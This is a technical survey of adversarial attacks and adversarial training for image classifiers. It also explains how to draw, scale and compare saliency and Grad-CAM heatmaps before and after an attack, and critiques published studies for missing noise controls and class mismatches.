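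AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack is usually weaker than the others, but masking doesn't affect it. On one of the defences above, Square Attack cut accuracy to 35.82%, while PGD with cross-entropy left it at 89.48%.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks from published defences. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 45.8% they had measured with their own PGD.

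AutoAttack is now the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses it for every entry. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the defence that has best survived these tests. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on a clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

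$$\tilde J = 0.5\,J(\theta, x, y) + 0.5\,J\big(\theta,\, x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\, y\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes training a network on FGSM images that were regenerated throughout training. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this cut the error rate on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate was 86.2% after training on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn evenly from between −ε and +ε. FGSM training also slightly reduced errors on clean digits, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% in a larger network.

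These results already showed a hint of masking. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM digits made on the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the attack used its own gradient. Its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found the reason by plotting the loss around individual images. Training on single-step attacks had made the loss curve sharply near the images, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards high loss farther away. A network can lower its training loss this way without removing the harmful perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, networks trained on FGSM images had no resistance to PGD.

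They therefore trained on PGD images instead. In their formulation, the attacker searches the box for the highest loss and training adjusts the weights to make that loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

FGSM approximates the solution to the inner problem with one gradient calculation, and PGD gets closer with several. The extra calculations take a lot of compute, so researchers keep trying to make single-step training work.

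### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can work for many epochs (passes through the training set) and then fail within a single epoch. The network keeps resisting FGSM but loses almost all its resistance to PGD. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, for example, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from a random starting point, and compared the network from its best epoch with the one at the end of training.

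| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best epoch | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 17.85% |
| End of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that robustness had more than doubled.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a similar collapse, in which accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a rerun that saved the weights every 100 batches, PGD accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% between two saved versions, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the single-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack had stopped finding harmful perturbations. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so short PGD runs are a poor test for this failure.

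### Remedies and their results

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by what they change. Some start FGSM from a random point, or add more noise and remove the clipping that follows. Others penalise the network when its gradient changes too much, or adapt the step size during training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) adds methods that reuse perturbations from earlier in training as the starting point.

Pan compares many of these on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using AutoAttack:

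| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% |
| FGSM with larger noise | 47.77% |
| FGSM with a gradient-alignment penalty | 47.99% |
| LIET, which removes label information from the attack | 49.99% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the test uses the weights from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, before the collapse. The random start helps on average but is unreliable. Its results had a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, and Zhao and colleagues' network collapsed even with one. The best single-step methods now almost match PGD training in less time. A run of Pan's method took about an hour, compared with two for PGD training.

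Noise may not be essential for preventing the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that changing the norm that shapes the FGSM step prevented it in its tests, with only 2% more computation than plain FGSM training. But its best result, 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, also used a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs.

### What causes the collapse

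*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD early in training, but far less once the loss surface becomes sharply curved. This is why FGSM stops working as a training attack.

Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and tested networks with weights along the line from this average to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level all along the line, while PGD accuracy fell by 69–77%. Because the loss changes so little, training does almost nothing to undo the drift. To correct it, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points.

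This worked in all four runs on CIFAR-10, for a method that had collapsed in half its runs without the reset. Pan calculates that four successful runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Pan measured the drift most closely in plain FGSM training, so the explanation applies to that case better than the remedy does.

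Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training images that later triggers a chosen label. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain a pattern that depends on the class, and the network learns a separate route from that pattern to the correct label. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images restored some robustness, but the collapse soon returned. Penalising weights far from their layer's average kept training stable.

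*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse, the network also almost completely stopped using features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. This change could equally be a result of the collapse or its cause.

These findings are compatible. A network could learn to recognise the perturbation, as Zhao and colleagues propose, by drifting in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. Pan's measurements are the more direct evidence, but they show more clearly why the collapse goes uncorrected than what starts it.

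### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the RobustBench results with those of the best ordinary classifiers. The most robust network on each dataset scored as follows.

| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

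The CIFAR-10 figure is well above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, but an attacker can still change the label of many images that the newer network classifies correctly when clean. The ImageNet figure is for a limit half as large, so it doesn't mean that ImageNet networks are almost as robust as CIFAR-10 networks.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images. Part of the gap in the table comes from comparing different designs, but when Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the robust networks were still less accurate by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

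Both leading networks use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small deviations in a trained network's features. Its developers designed an attack against it, which lowered accuracy on a smaller CIFAR-10 network further than 50-step PGD did. MeanSparse still improved robustness, but the leaderboard figures may be slightly too high. They are also not very recent, since the newest networks in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

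## Drawing comparable heatmaps before and after the attack

Accuracy under attack measures how often the label changes, but not which parts of the image the network was using when it changed. To find those parts, people usually compare a heatmap of the original image with one of the attacked image. Each heatmap is drawn for one class, and a successful attack changes the predicted class. If each map is drawn for the class the network predicted, the two maps can look different even when the attack has barely altered the map for either class.

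### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew saliency maps for a deep ImageNet classifier in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class $c$.
2. Backpropagate from that class's logit $z_c$ to the pixels.
3. Discard the sign of each slope and keep its size.
4. For a colour image, keep the largest of the three slopes at each pixel.

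As a formula, for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, with $k$ running over the colour channels,

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|.$$

A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the logit a lot, by the same first-order approximation that FGSM uses. Brightness does not measure how much the pixel contributes now. In a weighted sum, a black pixel contributes nothing to the logit, but its gradient can still be large.

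The heatmap should use the logit rather than the softmax probability. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) includes an exercise on the difference. By the chain rule, with two classes and a single logit, the slope of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the logit. If an attack lowers $p$ from 0.999 to 0.6, that factor rises from 0.001 to 0.24, so the probability map becomes about 240 times brighter even if the slopes of the logit stay the same.

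### How the map relates to the perturbation

FGSM uses only the sign of each value in a gradient, while the saliency map uses only the size. The attack therefore changes pixels that the map shows as unimportant by as much as those it shows as important.

Pixels that look faint on the map can together account for much of FGSM's predicted effect, which is ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Suppose a tenth of an image's pixels have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 0.1. The rest look almost black on the map, but there are so many of them that they contribute 47% of the sum.

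It follows that laying an FGSM perturbation over a heatmap is uninformative. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, scored how well a perturbation δ coincides with the brightest 30% of a heatmap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\|B \circ \delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2},$$

where $B$ is 1 in the bright region and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies the two entry by entry. If every pixel moves by ε, the score is √0.3, or 0.55, wherever the bright region happens to be. Of the four attacks that Xu and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a repeated version of FGSM scored lowest, and they put this down to its use of signs.

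They also describe a better way to find which part of a perturbation caused the misclassification. They divide the image into blocks of 13×13 pixels, remove the perturbation from one block at a time, and record how much the true class's logit recovers and the wrong class's logit falls. The test is slow, but unlike a heatmap, it measures the perturbation's effect directly.

The two gradients also start from different quantities. A saliency map uses one class's logit, while FGSM uses the loss, whose gradient mixes the logit gradients of all the classes. Take a two-class network that gives the correct class A a probability of 0.6, and a pixel with a slope of 3 for A's logit and 3.1 for B's. The pixel is bright on both saliency maps. Its slope in the loss is only

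$$(0.6 - 1)(3) + 0.4(3.1) = 0.04,$$

because raising the pixel helps both classes almost equally. FGSM still raises it by the full ε, and so increases the logit of the class it is attacking. Saliency for class A is therefore a poor guide to which pixels the attack can use to separate A from B. For that, one would have to map the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

### A flipped label with an unchanged map

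In the four-pixel classifier, the slopes of the logit are the weights, whatever the image. The saliency map is (0.5, 1, 1.5, 0.5) before the attack and (0.5, 1, 1.5, 0.5) after it, although the label has flipped. Someone who expected the map to explain the mistake would find nothing there. (A map of the loss gradient would keep the same pattern but become 47% brighter, because the classifier is further from the correct answer.)

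Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the general rule. For a small perturbation η and a smooth network, the logit's gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla_x z_c(x+\eta) - \nabla_x z_c(x) \approx H\eta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as each pixel changes. For a linear model $H$ is zero, so no perturbation can move the map.

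A saliency map can also change completely while the output stays the same. Suppose a logit equals the larger of two pixel values, as in a max-pooling unit, and the pixels are 0.60 and 0.59. The map is (1, 0) because only the larger pixel affects the logit. If the first pixel falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01, the map becomes (0, 1), but the logit is still 0.60.

A change in the saliency map is evidence that the gradient changed somewhere between the original image and the attacked one, but the label can flip without such a change. The maps of deep networks usually do change, since the gradient varies a great deal along the line that Sotoudeh and Thakur traced from an image to its FGSM version. That could be a side effect of the network's curvature rather than the reason for the wrong label. Ghorbani and colleagues add that both maps are still correct, since each gives the network's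 sensitivity at a different point.

### Grad-CAM

Saliency maps are often speckled, because neighbouring pixels can have very different slopes. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, gives a smoother and coarser picture by working with the feature maps of a convolutional layer. Writing $A^k$ for feature map $k$ and $N$ for the number of positions in it:

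1. Run the image through the network and store the chosen layer's feature maps.
2. Backpropagate from the class's logit to those feature maps, not all the way to the pixels.
3. Average the slopes over each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

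Selvaraju and colleagues mostly use the last convolutional layer, which responds to larger structures such as parts of objects but still preserves their location. In VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, that layer's maps are 14×14, so each cell covers a 16×16 block of a 224×224 photograph. The smooth blobs in a published Grad-CAM picture come from the enlargement in step 5, and their exact outlines mean little.

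The ReLU in step 4 keeps only the evidence in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it the maps sometimes marked more than the object in question. In a comparison, however, the ReLU hides changes in the evidence against the class. If a location's total for class A drops from −0.5 to −3, the evidence against A has grown sixfold, but the map is black there both times. The totals from before the ReLU are therefore worth saving as well.

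Many networks, including ResNets, finish by pooling each feature map into one number and taking a weighted sum of the results. For these networks, the Grad-CAM weights at the last layer are the classifier's own weights, up to a constant factor, so they are the same for every image. Before the ReLU, the result equals that of the older class activation mapping (CAM) method. The attack can therefore change a given class's map only by changing the feature maps. VGG-16 has further layers after its last convolution, so the attack can change the Grad-CAM weights too. Combining the clean image's weights with the attacked image's feature maps separates the two effects.

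### Two locations and two classes

A very small example network shows how misleading a map of the predicted class can be. Its last convolutional layer has two channels and two locations, left and right. The network sums each channel over the two locations, then computes a logit for each of two classes from those sums. The channel weights are 1 and 0.2 for class A, and 0.1 and 1 for class B.

On the clean image, the first channel's map is (2, 0) and the second's is (0, 1). The channel totals are 2 and 1, so the logit for A is 2 + 0.2 = 2.2, the logit for B is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, and the network correctly predicts A. The attack changes the maps to (1.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 2.2). The totals are now 1.8 and 2.5, which gives A a logit of 2.3 and B a logit of 2.68, so the network now predicts B.

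Because pooling here is a plain sum, the Grad-CAM weights equal the class weights exactly. For class A on the clean image, the left location gets 1(2) + 0.2(0) = 2 and the right gets 1(0) + 0.2(1) = 0.2. The other maps follow in the same way:

| Class drawn | Image | Left | Right | Share on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 2.00 | 0.20 | 9% |
| A | Attacked | 1.66 | 0.64 | 28% |
| B | Clean | 0.20 | 1.00 | 83% |
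| B | Attacked | 0.46 | 2.22 | 83% |

Most software draws the heatmap for the predicted class by default, so the map switches from class A to class B when the attack changes the prediction. The reader would then see (2, 0.2) before the attack and (0.46, 2.22) after it. Nearly all of this jump comes from the switch in class, though the reader would probably conclude that the attack had moved the model's attention from left to right. B's map already peaked on the right before the attack, with the same share of its total there as afterward. A's map shifts somewhat but still peaks on the left.

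In this example, the attack strengthened evidence for B where some already existed. The logit for A even rose slightly, so the network still detected A. In a similar real case shown by Selvaraju and colleagues, VGG-16 labelled an attacked photograph of a dog and a cat "airliner" with over 99.99% confidence, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still marked the right animals.

Drawing the heatmap only for the predicted class can also hide a change caused by the attack. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found that the Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class stayed in the same region, while the one for the true class was strongly distorted.

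### Four maps on one scale

The remedy is to draw heatmaps for two classes on both the original and attacked images, as Xu and colleagues do. Class A is the true label, and class B is the label the network gives the attacked image. If the attack doesn't change the label, B can be the class with the second-highest score on the attacked image, but those images belong in a separate group. The four heatmaps allow a fair comparison of each class before and after the attack.

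Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove that for some heatmaps at least one of these comparisons must show a change. Their result applies when each map's values add up to the class's logit, as they do in the two-location example. Writing $I(x, A)$ for the map of class A on image $x$, and using the sum of absolute differences as the distance,

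$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,A)-I(x',A)\|_1 + \|I(x,B)-I(x',B)\|_1\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(z_A(x) - z_B(x)\big).$$

The inequality holds because the attack must erase A's lead over B to flip the label. Each map adds up to its logit, so a logit cannot change by more than the total change in its map. In the example, A led by 1.0 on the clean image, so the left side must be at least half of that, 0.5. It is 1.13, the average of the total changes in A's map (0.78) and B's map (1.48).

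No such guarantee exists for one class alone. Boopathy and colleagues built attacks that flipped the label and left the true class's map almost intact, but the wrong class's map still changed a great deal. Earlier researchers had concluded that attacks could easily avoid detection in heatmaps. Boopathy and colleagues attribute that conclusion to measuring only one class.

The guarantee covers CAM and a few other methods, but not saliency maps. A saliency map's values don't add up to the logit, which is why the four-pixel map could stay exactly the same. The guarantee also concerns only how much a map changes, not where, so a map that fades evenly and keeps its peak in the same place can satisfy it.

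Whether such fading is visible depends on the colour scale. If the software scales each map to a maximum of 1, B's clean map becomes (0.2, 1) and its attacked map (0.21, 1). The two look identical, although the evidence for B has more than doubled. Xu and colleagues avoid this by dividing all the maps by the largest value in any of them. B's maps are then (0.09, 0.45) and (0.21, 1), and the growth is obvious. A second set of maps, each divided by its own total, is useful for questions about location, as long as the caption states which scale applies.

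Everything else, including the heatmap method, layer, enlargement and any smoothing, should stay the same across the four maps. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM distinguishes classes less well in shallower layers of a ResNet, so maps from different layers would differ even for an unchanged image. Drawing the clean map twice is a quick check on the code, because the two copies should match exactly.

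### Choosing a distance

Comparing heatmaps by eye is unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that some kinds of heatmap still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. A numerical measure of similarity is better, but each of the common ones misses some differences.

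**Rank correlation** orders the pixels of each map from faintest to brightest and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed one. Spearman's version correlates the ranks, and Kendall's counts how many pairs of pixels keep their order. Both use only the order of the pixels, not how bright they are. In the two-location example, the order stays the same for classes A and B, so the rank correlation is 1 for each, although the sums of absolute differences are 0.78 and 1.48. On a full-sized saliency map, faint pixels far outnumber bright ones, so changes in their order can dominate the result even when nobody would notice them.

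Keeping or dropping the signs can change the result of a comparison if the heatmaps have negative values. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the rank correlation between certain signed maps and the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation for the same maps without their signs stayed well above zero.

**Overlap of the top pixels** counts how many of the brightest $k$ pixels in one map are also among the brightest $k$ in the other. It focuses on the part of the map that people look at, but it treats a bright spot that moves by one pixel as a complete miss. The count also needs a baseline, because two unrelated 224×224 maps would share about 20 of their top 1,000 pixels (2%) by chance. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far a map's centre of mass moved, and found that this matched people's impression of the change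 better than rank correlation or overlap did.

**Structural similarity (SSIM)** is the same index that people use for image quality. For a small window at the same place in maps $P$ and $Q$,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_P\mu_Q + C_1}{\mu_P^2+\mu_Q^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{PQ}+C_2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2+C_2},$$

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, $\sigma_{PQ}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score averages over the windows.

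Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise alone pushes SSIM towards zero, because independent noise increases the variances but not the covariance. Suppose two maps contain the same pattern, each with independent noise of three times the pattern's variance. The second factor is then about 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and a reader might think the maps are almost unrelated. Binder and colleagues were criticising a test that compares maps from two networks, but the same arithmetic applies to maps for two images. This sensitivity to noise makes SSIM a poor choice for raw saliency maps and a more reasonable one for Grad-CAM.

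Grad-CAM has the opposite problem. Two maps that share large black areas score as similar even if their bright areas don't overlap, because wherever both maps are black, every mean and variance is zero and the formula gives 1.

*Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues, 2022) compares clean and FGSM heatmaps using the distance (1 − SSIM)/2. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, but unrelated maps have a distance near 0.5 because their SSIM is near 0. A distance of 0.3 is therefore more than halfway from identical to unrelated.

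For saliency maps, the overlap of the top pixels and the shift in the centre of mass are the easiest to interpret. For Grad-CAM, the sum of absolute differences on a shared scale shows how much the evidence changed, and the centre of mass shows whether it moved. Researchers should pick the measures before looking at the results, since in the two-location example A changed more when measured by location and B changed more when measured by amount.

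### The random-sign control for heatmaps

A large distance between the two heatmaps may have little to do with the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues tested random-sign perturbations as a control on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000 for each of the three heatmap methods. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, which fits the idea that the broad pattern is more stable than small bright spots.

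If an FGSM study reported an overlap of 25% at the same ε without a control, the result might thus be an effect of noise. The control heatmaps should use the same drawing settings and the same classes A and B as the FGSM run, because the random perturbation will usually leave the label at A and so provide no class B.

The useful result is the difference between the two distances for each image. If the overlap is 25% under FGSM and 28% under random signs, the attack's direction added almost nothing to the map's movement, but if the overlaps are 25% and 70%, the direction contributed substantially.

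The movement may still have nothing to do with the wrong label. One way to check is to compare the flipped images with those that FGSM failed to flip, which received a perturbation of the same size, computed in the same way. If the maps for class A moved as far in both groups, the movement doesn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and the heatmaps don't support a caption that attributes the mistake to a shift in attention.

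## What heatmaps show under attack, and how far to trust them

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how far FGSM moves Grad-CAM heatmaps in five face-recognition networks. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained the final layers to recognise 50 people from VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. For each test image, they measured the distance between the clean and attacked heatmaps as (1 − SSIM)/2, which is near 0.5 for unrelated maps. The distance averaged 0.127 at ε = 0.01 and 0.251 at ε = 0.1 across the five networks. They conclude that networks fail under attack because the region involved in the decision shifts.

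| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Heatmap distance, ε = 0.01 | Heatmap distance, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.89% | 91.55% | 89.86% | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.54% | 91.89% | 70.60% | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.87% | 92.22% | 61.82% | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| Inception v3 | 88.51% | 88.51% | 25.33% | 0.161 | 0.296 |
| Xception | 92.56% | 92.56% | 56.41% | 0.162 | 0.280 |

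The table only weakly supports that conclusion. At ε = 0.01 the heatmaps had moved half as far, on average, as they did at 0.1, but accuracy had hardly changed. Two networks scored the same as before, two scored 1.35 points higher, and VGG16 scored slightly lower. The percentages fit a test set of 296 images, so each rise amounts to four images and VGG16's loss to one.

At ε = 0.1, the heatmap distance is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. ResNet-50 and Inception v3 have almost the same distance, but one recognises 70.60% of the faces and the other recognises 25.33%. Between ε = 0.075 and 0.1, Inception v3 lost another 10 points of accuracy while its heatmap distance fell slightly, from 0.297 to 0.296.

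VGG16 fits the explanation best, with the smallest shift and the fewest errors, and Chakraborty and colleagues call it the most stable of the five networks. But they computed the perturbations for these figures on ResNet-50 and transferred them to the other networks, so the figures show that VGG16 resisted a perturbation made for a different network. When they attacked VGG16 using its own gradient, on one example photograph, the attack succeeded and the heatmap clearly shifted.

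ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than three of the other networks that received its perturbations. This is odd because an attack usually does the most damage to the network whose gradient it uses. The size of the perturbation may have caused much of the damage, regardless of its direction, and a random-sign control would have shown whether it did. Chakraborty and colleagues also don't specify which class each heatmap represents. If they used the predicted class, part of the heatmap shift at ε = 0.1 comes from the change of class. A change of class can't explain much of the shift at ε = 0.01, where few labels changed.

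### Attacks on every pixel and attacks on a few

Kotyan and Vargas compared two attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. PGD, like FGSM, changes every pixel slightly. Pixel Attack changes a few pixels strongly and needs only the network's outputs.

Under PGD, the saliency maps for both the true class and the wrong one became more diffuse around the object. The wrong class's Grad-CAM map moved close to where the true class's map had been on the clean image, so the predicted class's map stayed in place. Kotyan and Vargas infer that PGD changes the activations inside the region of interest but not the region itself. Under Pixel Attack, by contrast, the saliency map for the wrong class concentrated on the altered pixels, while the map for the true class hardly changed.

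The main figures for these results show only two images attacked with PGD and three with Pixel Attack, with no numerical distance or noise control. The reported effect of Pixel Attack, that the Grad-CAM map moved either towards the altered pixels or away from them, is also too vague to test because almost any movement would fit it.

*IAP* (2025) tested a related kind of attack, which confines the perturbation to one patch of the image, and recorded how often the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell outside the patch. This happened in 53.70% of the attacked images for ResNet-50 and in more than 70% for every other network tested, so altered pixels often fail to attract the peak. However, a randomly placed peak would usually miss a small patch too, so the ResNet-50 figure probably means that the patch attracted the peak more often than chance. The natural baseline is how often the clean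 image's peak falls in the same area.

Several other papers show heatmaps moving off the object, but only in selected pictures, which don't establish how often this happens. In *STROKE* (2026), occlusions nominally limited to 2% of the image often shifted ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps to other regions. *XSPA* (2026) used X-shaped perturbations on models that process images and text together, and the compact peaks of the clean maps broke up into several weaker ones. *ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) shows heatmaps for photographs of fires, floods and traffic accidents. As ε grows, the bright area for the fire drifts from the flames and smoke to places with no fire.

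### A study in which the maps looked the same

*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) reports nearly the opposite result. Gu and Tresp attacked VGG16 on ImageNet photographs with FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. For every existing heatmap method they tried, the map for the predicted class looked the same on the attacked and clean images.

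One could count this as a strength, since the heatmap still finds the object. Gu and Tresp disagree. The network has made a different decision, so they think that a useful explanation should differ as well. They blame the habit of drawing one class at a time. Many classes draw on the same pixels, and the label depends on which logit is larger, so they map the difference between two classes instead. For classes *k* and *m*, with saliency maps $s^k$ and $s^m$, they divide each map by its total and subtract:

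$$D^k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s^k}{\sum_i s^k_i} - \frac{s^m}{\sum_i s^m_i}\right).$$

They do this separately for each colour channel. Suppose the maps over three pixels are (5, 3, 2) for class *k* and (8, 6, 6) for class *m*. Both peak at the first pixel. Dividing each map by its total gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The difference map is then (0.1, 0, 0) for *k*, which peaks at the first pixel, and (0, 0, 0.1) for *m*, which peaks at the third.

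In Gu and Tresp's example of a vulture photograph, the difference map marked the bird's head when an attack failed to change the label, and its wings when an attack succeeded and the network labeled the bird a "kite". Gu and Tresp also altered the pixels that each method marked in images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Altering the pixels marked by their own method restored more of the network's accuracy. That test is better evidence than the pictures because it checks whether the marked pixels affect the network's output. However, when the two maps being subtracted are nearly equal, small errors in either can dominate the difference.

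### How much the class, the method and the attack explain

Chakraborty and colleagues found that FGSM changed the heatmaps, while Gu and Tresp found that the maps looked unchanged. Both used FGSM, though Gu and Tresp report no ε and their perturbations may have been smaller. Their different ways of measuring change probably explain more of the disagreement. An average distance of 0.127 corresponds to an SSIM of about 0.75, and two blurred maps with that score can look much alike. The choice of network also matters, since Gu and Tresp used only VGG16, whose maps changed least in the face-recognition study.

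Kotyan and Vargas show only a few heatmaps, but these allow a cleaner comparison because they all come from one network and one set of methods. Under PGD, the map stayed in place for one class and was strongly distorted for another. With the class held fixed, changing the attack turned a diffuse saliency map into one concentrated on a few pixels. The class and the attack therefore both seem to matter, and a claim such as "the attack shifts the network's attention" means little unless the class, heatmap method and attack are specified.

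*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) also found that different attacks on the same photograph gave different Grad-CAM maps, and that the clean maps did not always mark the object, even when the label was correct. A map that misses the object after an attack may have missed it before, so any comparison must include the clean map.

### VGG-16 layer by layer, against Gaussian noise

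Most of these comparisons lack a noise control, but Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues included one in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*. They ran DLFuzz, an attack that tries to activate as many of a network's units as possible, on 1,000 ImageNet images and obtained 93 adversarial examples for VGG-16. For each, they made a second image by adding Gaussian noise with the same statistical properties as the perturbation. They then drew a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer and calculated its cosine similarity to the clean image's map at that layer.

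In most layers, heatmaps for the adversarial images had a lower median similarity to the clean maps than those for the noisy images, and the results varied more. The differences tended to grow in deeper layers, with the lowest medians at the first convolutions of the fourth and fifth of the five blocks. Gaussian noise also moved the heatmaps but usually left the label unchanged. The comparison supports the view that a perturbation's direction, as well as its size, affects how far the heatmap moves.

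Renkhoff and colleagues call a layer "compromised" when an adversarial image's similarity falls below the median for the noisy images. By this rule, an attack had a 40% chance of compromising a layer at the standard strength and an 80% chance at double strength. But half of the noisy images fall below their own median, so noise alone would compromise a layer 50% of the time. It is hard to reconcile the attack's lower rate of 40% with the finding that adversarial images had a lower median similarity than noisy images in most layers. The 80% figure does exceed 50%, but if the threshold still came from the weaker noise, the attack could have crossed it only because its perturbation was larger.

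Their comparison may also have the class problem. All 93 adversarial images had changed labels, but most of the noisy ones had not. If the software drew each heatmap for the predicted class, the adversarial maps switched class and most of the noisy maps didn't. That would lower the similarity scores for the adversarial maps even if the attack had not changed the map for either class.

### Randomised weights as a test of the heatmap

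A before-and-after comparison also assumes that the heatmap reflects what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests of this assumption. In the first, they compared heatmaps before and after randomising the network's weights. In the second, they trained another network on the same images with shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of the original. A method whose heatmaps barely change in either test cannot reveal much about the trained network.

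Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a saliency map but discards every negative slope at each ReLU on the way back to the image, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes and needs no training.

Kotyan and Vargas used guided backpropagation for their saliency maps. Because guided backpropagation failed the tests, some of what those maps show may be the outline of the object, which the attack barely alters. Their Grad-CAM results don't share this weakness. Other researchers changed their methods in response to the tests. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), for example, used plain gradients and a smoothed version of them because these had passed.

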